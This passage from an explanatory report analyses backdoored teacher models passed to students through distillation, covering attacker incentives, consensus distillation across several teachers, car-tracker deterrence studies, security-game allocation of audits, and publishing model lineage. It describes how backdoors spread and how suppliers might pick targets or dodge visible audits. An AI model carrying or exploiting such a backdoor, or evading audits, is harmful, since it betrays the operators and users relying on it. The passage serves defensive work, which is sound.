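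All three explanations could be partly true. A large search comparing popular models on public hubs with their stated originals would help to distinguish between the explanations. If it found nothing, poor detection would be a less convincing explanation for models that attackers had edited directly, though the search would provide little evidence about students.

Easier methods also can't always replace a backdoor. Malware in a teacher model doesn't pass to its students, but a backdoor can, so it can reach even a deployment on a closed network that the supplier could never enter directly. An attacker who wants to reach that particular deployment may find the backdoor worth the extra effort.

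## How defences change which deployments are attacked

Defences against a backdoored teacher affect different parts of the supplier's calculation. Some make developers less likely to adopt the teacher. Others make an attack less likely to succeed, reduce the supplier's gain from it, or make somebody more likely to expose the backdoor.

The table applies each type of defence to the earlier example, in which the release was worth 100 to the supplier and an attack on the coding agent had an expected profit of 9,000. The first three protect only the coding agent.

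| Defence | Assumed effect | Value of the release | Expected profit from attacking the coding agent after it has adopted the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100 | 9,000 |
| Checking a model's origin, or using only trusted suppliers | Halves the probability of adoption | −125 | 9,000 |
| Several teachers, less predictable training data or a different base model | Halves the ease | −150 | 4,000 |
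| Fewer tool permissions, or less data within reach | Halves the payoff | −150 | 4,000 |
| Audits and shared incident reports | Double the probability of exposure | −200 | 9,000 |

A supplier who foresaw any of these changes would not publish the teacher. Once the teacher has been published and the coding agent's developer has used it, the agent becomes a less attractive target only if attacking it gets harder or less rewarding. In reality a teacher has many possible victims, so one developer's precautions hardly affect the value of releasing it. Checks on a teacher's origin and shared incident reports can therefore discourage releases only if many developers take part.

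Checking a model's origin means confirming that a file comes from the developer it names. This would have caught the fake Privacy Filter, but it can't catch a backdoor planted by an insider at the real developer. If everyone used the same few trusted suppliers, unknown uploaders would lose most of their victims, and a successful insider would reach more people. The remaining attacks would then come mainly from insiders and arrive through more reputable models.

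Developers can make an attack harder with fairly little effort by training students on text instead of the teacher's probabilities, or on private data the supplier couldn't have predicted. Both defences worked well in the experiments on inheritance, with exceptions. Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's is less dependable, since a Mistral student inherited a backdoor from a Llama 2 teacher.

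Halving the payoff of an attack reduces the supplier's profit as much as halving the ease, but the operator can do it without knowing anything about the backdoor, and it usually limits the damage from attacks that succeed. For example, an agent without access to customer records can't leak them, even if its teacher was backdoored.

### Using only what several teachers agree on

Most of these defences are ordinary good practice. A newer one changes distillation so that a student learns mainly what several teachers have in common. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) start from datasets that different sources collected for the same task. They expect the sources to share the skill the developer wants and to differ in any unwanted behaviour.

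The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of one base model on each dataset, and these copies become the teachers. The teachers then write new training responses together, one token at a time, and a fresh copy of the base model learns from the responses. In the simplest version, each possible token $v$ gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the results are rescaled to add up to one:

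$$\pi_{\min}(v) = \frac{\min_i \pi_i(v)}{\sum_u \min_i \pi_i(u)}$$

A second version of the rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers have raised a token's probability, or all have lowered it, the rule keeps the smallest of their changes. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. It then rescales the results in the same way.

Here is an invented case with one poisoned and one clean teacher:

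| Next token | Base model | Poisoned teacher | Clean teacher | Average of the teachers | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 10% | 40% | 60% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| Harmful | 1% | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 2% | 1% |
| Anything else | 89% | 10% | 39% | 24.5% | 20% | 49% |

Averaging leaves the harmful token with half the probability that the poisoned teacher gives it, whereas under either of the other two rules the clean teacher can block it. Narang and colleagues prove that a common alternative, penalising a student for moving away from any of its teachers, is a form of averaging and so has the same weakness.

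They tested the method on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the first two tests below, the useful skill was ending each response with a joke. In the third, it was recognising what a user was asking for.

| Unwanted behaviour in the teachers | Useful skill in the student | Unwanted behaviour in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two teachers began its responses with its own odd word | 94.1% of responses | None in 320 responses |
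| Two teachers had picked up a liking for pandas or eagles from number sequences | 86.2% of responses | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| One, two or three of four teachers had learned to give bad medical advice | 86.4% to 87.5% of requests | 2.5% to 5.0% of medical answers |

The method caused no measurable loss in the third test, where the teachers recognised 85.3% to 87.2% of requests and the base model 65.8%. The loss was larger in a separate experiment with six teachers, five of which had learned to give bad medical advice. A student trained on all the data together gave bad advice in 28 of 320 answers and ended 280 with a joke. The student trained on the teachers' agreement gave bad advice in 12 and ended only 203 with a joke.

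Requiring every teacher to agree can remove a skill. When one of four teachers hadn't taught the joke, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 responses. Accepting anything that three of the four supported brought the jokes back in 104. But in the medical test, the same relaxation let through bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one bad teacher, 13 with two and 36 with three. A developer should therefore require agreement from more teachers than one attacker could plausibly control, but from no more than are likely to teach the skill.

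This is why the teachers' origins matter. Suppose a developer picks two teachers, and each has a 5% chance of coming from the same malicious supplier. If the choices are independent, the chance that both come from that supplier is 0.25%. If one teacher is a renamed copy of the other, the chance is 5%, and the second teacher adds no protection. Narang and colleagues warn that one actor posing as several sources can manufacture the agreement that the method relies on. Teachers from different uploaders may also be derived from the same popular model.

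In the training experiments, the teachers and the student all started from the same base model, so the method probably offers no protection if that model already has a backdoor. The unwanted behaviours in these experiments did not need a trigger. The minimum rule should limit a triggered behaviour in the same way if only one teacher has it, but that is an inference. Narang and colleagues also did not test the rule against suppliers who know it and adapt their data to it.

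Any capability lost to a defence affects every request, while the protection matters only for the few that an attacker sends. Samsinger and colleagues calculate this trade-off for a defence that reduces an image classifier's accuracy on normal pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. If every error is equally harmful, the defence is worthwhile only when attackers have altered more than about 17% of the pictures. If an error caused by an attacker did 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the defence would be worthwhile once about one picture in 5,000 was an attack. An operator whose student model can move money might therefore accept the loss of capability, but the owner of a hobby chatbot probably shouldn't.

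### Fewer attacks, or the same attacks elsewhere?

A defence deters an attacker if it makes them give up, and displaces them if they move to another target or method instead. The operator of the protected deployment sees fewer attacks either way, but only deterrence makes everyone safer.

Protecting one deployment displaces attacks to others only when something forces the supplier to choose between targets, such as a shortage of staff or the risk that each attack will expose the backdoor. Without such a constraint, the supplier would already attack every deployment that promised a profit. For example, a spy agency that can handle only three intrusions at once will replace a target that becomes too difficult, but a fully automated attack has no such staffing limit.

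Payment fraud in Britain shows how quickly attackers can change methods. Böhme and Moore (2010) report that when banks replaced signatures with PINs for card payments, fraud in shops declined, but criminals began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection. Fraud in online shopping and other remote purchases also rose, by much more than the banks had forecast. A supplier who found backdoors too difficult could similarly go back to ordinary malware.

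### A hidden car tracker that protected other people's cars

The best-known evidence that a defence can help people who don't have it comes from LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car. If a thief takes the car, the police activate the transmitter and follow its signal. Nothing on the outside of a car shows whether it has one.

Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied LoJack's effect on car theft in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, a 1997 working paper. Their data covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994. The company needed local police to cooperate, so LoJack reached cities at different times, starting in Massachusetts in 1986. Ayres and Levitt used these differences in timing, along with data on the local economy, policing and age distribution, to study how theft changed as LoJack arrived.

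NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one car theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was little sign that car thieves had switched to them. LoJack doesn't stop anyone from stealing the car it is in, so a fall in thefts had to come from its effect on thieves in general. Police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had a LoJack, compared with about 60% of all stolen cars, and arrests were three times as common.

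*Lojack*, a set of lecture slides about the study, shows how so few devices could matter. Only about 2% of a city's cars had one after five years. But a workshop that takes apart stolen cars handles many of them, and one transmitter can lead the police to its door. If 3% of cars have LoJack, a workshop that handles 50 a year has a 78% chance of receiving at least one:

$$1 - 0.97^{50} = 0.78$$

At 100 cars, the chance is 95%. NBER reports that LoJack led to the break-up of 53 such workshops in Los Angeles alone.

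The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after LoJack arrived, but crime was changing rapidly in those years for other reasons. Cities that got LoJack were also larger than the average in the study and had about 50% more car thefts per person, so simply comparing them with other cities would be misleading.

Owners of these devices received less than 10% of the total benefit, and everyone else in the area shared the rest. NBER concludes that a free market will supply far too few of them, and that the discounts insurers offered were too small to correct this.

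### What happened when thieves knew which cars had it

In Mexico, Ford installed LoJack only in certain new models in four states, and its dealers advertised this, so thieves could tell which cars to avoid. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of cars stolen from 1999 to 2004 to measure how the risk of theft changed for each model in each state. He compared each model in each state with its own past because thefts might have shifted to states without LoJack, which would make those states an unreliable comparison.

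The risk of theft fell by 48% for the cars protected by LoJack, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. In states without LoJack, thefts of the same models rose by about 22 a year, or 18% of the reduction. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear evidence that thieves had switched to other models, probably because many were supplying parts for particular cars.

Visible protection sent some thieves to unprotected owners, but most of the prevented thefts did not reappear in the places Gonzalez-Navarro could check. The exact share that did reappear is uncertain. *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008), an earlier version of the study, concluded that most of the prevented thefts moved to neighbouring states.

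Gonzalez-Navarro, citing a 1994 review by Hesseling, describes evidence of crime shifting from one place to another as elusive. Displacement may be uncommon, or researchers may often miss it. The 22 additional thefts would have been almost invisible in Mexico's total, and he found them because he knew which car models to look at. An assessor shouldn't assume that protecting one deployment moves every attack elsewhere, or that it moves none.

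Operators of student models could get a similar benefit from hidden monitoring that reports suspicious behaviour to everyone using the same teacher. Suppose 2% of deployments have monitoring that always works, and a supplier can't tell which. A supplier who exploits 50 deployments has a 64% chance of running into it at least once, compared with 10% for one who exploits five. Hidden monitoring would therefore discourage mass exploitation much more than a few careful intrusions. As with LoJack, whoever pays for it would get only a small part of the benefit.

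A public statement that a deployment has such monitoring would mainly protect that deployment, because a supplier with limited time might instead attack a deployment that has made no such statement.

### Dividing audits when the attacker knows the plan

An organisation with several deployments has to consider that defending one may shift attacks to another. Researchers study this displacement with security games, mathematical models in which a defender divides limited protection among targets and an attacker responds.

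Suppose a bank has an internal model, a coding agent and a customer-service chatbot, all trained by the same teacher. A successful attack would gain the supplier 100 if it hit the internal model, 60 if it hit the coding agent and 20 if it hit the chatbot, and the bank would lose the same amount. The bank can afford to audit one model a month, which would stop any attack on that model that month. The supplier can make one attack a month and knows how often the bank audits each model, but not which one it will audit next. The table shows the supplier's expected gain from each choice, before subtracting its own costs.

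| Bank's plan | Internal model | Coding agent | Chatbot | Supplier's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always audit the internal model | 0 | 60 | 20 | Coding agent |
| Audit each a third of the time | 67 | 40 | 13 | Internal model |
| Internal model 62.5%, coding agent 37.5% | 37.5 | 37.5 | 20 | Either of the first two |

Protecting only the most valuable model moves the attack to the coding agent. Dividing the audits equally is even worse, because it wastes a third of them on a chatbot that the supplier wouldn't choose. The best plan makes the most valuable model and the coding agent equally attractive to the supplier, because moving an audit from one to the other would raise the supplier's gain from attacking the model it was taken from.

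In general, if $g_i$ is the gain from target $i$ and the bank can make $m$ audits a month, with at most one for each model, the best probability of auditing that target is

$$x_i = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{v}{g_i}\right)$$

where $v$ is the level that makes the probabilities add up to $m$. With one audit, $v$ is 37.5, and the chatbot gets none because its gain is already below that. With two audits, $v$ falls to about 13, and the bank should audit the chatbot about 35% of the time.

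The best plan can also deter the supplier entirely. If each attack costs 40, the supplier can still expect a profit of 20 from attacking the coding agent when only the internal model is audited, but every attack would lose money under the best plan.

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues) gives a similar example of a company with a public web server and a more valuable database behind it. If the company protects only the database, attacking the web server costs the attacker nothing. The best defence here splits the budget evenly between the two, even though the database is worth nine times as much to the attacker, because the database is much easier to defend.

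These results depend heavily on what the supplier knows. If it could see the audit schedule, it would attack the internal model whenever the bank was auditing the coding agent, and the coding agent otherwise. Its average gain under the plan that seemed best would then be 75, more than the 60 it could get if the bank always audited the internal model. If the supplier knew nothing about the audits and attacked the most valuable model, always auditing that model would stop every attack.

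The supplier must also know roughly what each target is worth. Real attackers usually have only partial knowledge. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the attacker starts with a guess about the defences and revises it after limited probing and seeing which attacks work. Against such an attacker, the evenly balanced plan is cautious but may not be the best choice.

The bank's losses from an attack may also differ from the supplier's gains. If two models were equally attractive to the supplier, the bank would then prefer an attack on the one that would hurt it less, and might audit the other a little more often.

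### Should developers publish which teacher they used?

When a developer publishes a student's origins, the student is easier to trace if somebody later discovers a backdoor in its teacher. Published origins also help developers avoid choosing two teachers that are copies of the same model.

Publishing the name of a model's teacher can also greatly shorten the supplier's search for targets, because valuable targets are far easier to pick out among a teacher's known students than among all deployments.

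Suppose an operator keeps its teacher secret, faces a 2% chance of attack each year, and would take three years to learn that the teacher was backdoored. If publishing the teacher's name raises the yearly chance to 6% but cuts the delay to one year, the operator faces about a 6% chance of attack before it learns this either way. Publishing is worthwhile if it shortens the delay by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. In practice, the operator would have to guess both factors, and publishing shortens the delay only if somebody finds the backdoor and exposes the teacher.

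A confidential register would avoid much of this conflict. Developers could give the full ancestry of their models to customers, auditors and an organisation that handles incident reports, and publish only what other users need. The organisation could then warn every affected operator without giving attackers a searchable list. But the register would be worth stealing, and outside researchers couldn't check its contents.

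The case for publicly naming a student's teacher is strongest when the student has few permissions and many people build on it. An attacker would gain little from a hobby chatbot, and people who build on it may need a warning about its teacher. Few or no outsiders build on a bank's internal model, so the bank gains little from telling the public which teacher it used.

### Preparing in advance or responding to attacks

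An organisation that doesn't know where attackers will strike could wait for an attack and then strengthen whatever was attacked. This can work well under some conditions.

Barth and colleagues study a defender who begins with no knowledge of the possible routes into a system. After each attack, the defender moves some of its budget towards the routes the attacker used. They compare this with the best fixed defence that someone with complete knowledge could have chosen in advance. If there are $n$ routes, all equally hard to defend, the attacker's average extra profit per attack is at most

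$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln n + 1)}{T}$$

where $B$ is the defender's budget and $T$ is the number of attacks so far. With ten routes, this limit is about 1% of the budget after 10,000 attacks and 14% after 100. So a defender who learns gradually from many attacks can do nearly as well as one who knew everything at the start.

A defender who responds to attacks can do better than one who prepares on the basis of wrong assumptions. Barth and colleagues give an example in which only one of several identical-looking targets has any value to the attacker. A defender who prepares in advance can't tell which one it is and so has to protect them all equally, while one who responds to attacks soon finds out.

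The result requires that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can see how each attack happened and move its budget freely. It holds even if the attacker knows the defender's strategy or isn't rational.

Böhme and Moore reach a similar conclusion from a different model. Their defender faces 25 threats and doesn't know exactly how much each would cost an attacker. The attacker knows these costs and always uses the cheapest threat. Some defenders can buy protection only at the start, while others can add more after each attack.

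| Defender's uncertainty about attackers' costs | Defences bought if there is only one chance | Defences bought at the start if more can follow | Share of rounds with an attack if more can follow | Return on security spending: one chance / more can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% | 51.5% / 51.5% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 6.1% | 31.2% / 52.8% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 15.7% | none / 35.2% |
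| Very high | 0 | 3 | 32.7% | none / 18.9% |

When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can respond later suffers more attacks but wastes less money on defences against threats that never appear. When uncertainty is high and the defender has only one chance to invest, the defender buys nothing. Böhme and Moore point out that the model includes only the defender's own losses, so a sensible choice for one company may harm others.

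Backdoored teachers fit these conditions poorly. No attacks have been publicly confirmed, so defenders have almost nothing to learn from. Barth and colleagues' formula gives a limit larger than the whole budget after five attacks on ten routes, so the limit guarantees nothing. An operator may never notice a quiet backdoor, and a supplier could exploit many students of one teacher before anyone can respond.

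An operator should take some precautions before any attack, especially those that don't depend on guessing the attack method. Restricting permissions is the clearest example. The operator should also make later changes easier by recording which teachers each student model descends from and keeping the data needed to retrain it with another teacher. Relying mainly on responding to attacks is more reasonable for low-value chatbots, where each incident is visible and does little harm.

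### Testing a defence where attackers would go next

A defence can look very effective if its developers test it only on the deployments that attackers used to prefer. Suppose attackers aim 90% of their attempts at students from model family A and 10% at students from family B. Suppose also that a new defence works well for A but not at all for B, and that attackers notice this.

| | Success rate in A | Success rate in B | Share of attacks on A | Overall success rate |
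|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 40% | 30% | 90% | 39% |
| With the defence, if attackers don't move | 5% | 30% | 90% | 7.5% |
| With the defence, if most attackers move | 5% | 30% | 10% | 27.5% |

An evaluator who tested the defence on the old mix of targets would measure an 81% reduction in the success rate, but the real reduction would be 29%. If some attackers gave up instead of moving to B, the number of successful attacks would fall further, so the evaluator also needs to estimate how many attempts remain.

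In a better test, the evaluator puts the defence in place and recalculates the supplier's expected profit from every deployment, including those without the defence. She then measures success on the deployments that are now most profitable. She should repeat the test with different assumptions about what the supplier can see, because the supplier may choose different deployments if the defence is hidden than if it is advertised.

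The test should also let the supplier adapt its methods. For distillation from several teachers, the evaluator could let one supplier control two or three, and include cases where all of them descend from the same altered base model. If the student still behaves well in those cases, the defence is likely to help against a supplier who knows about it.
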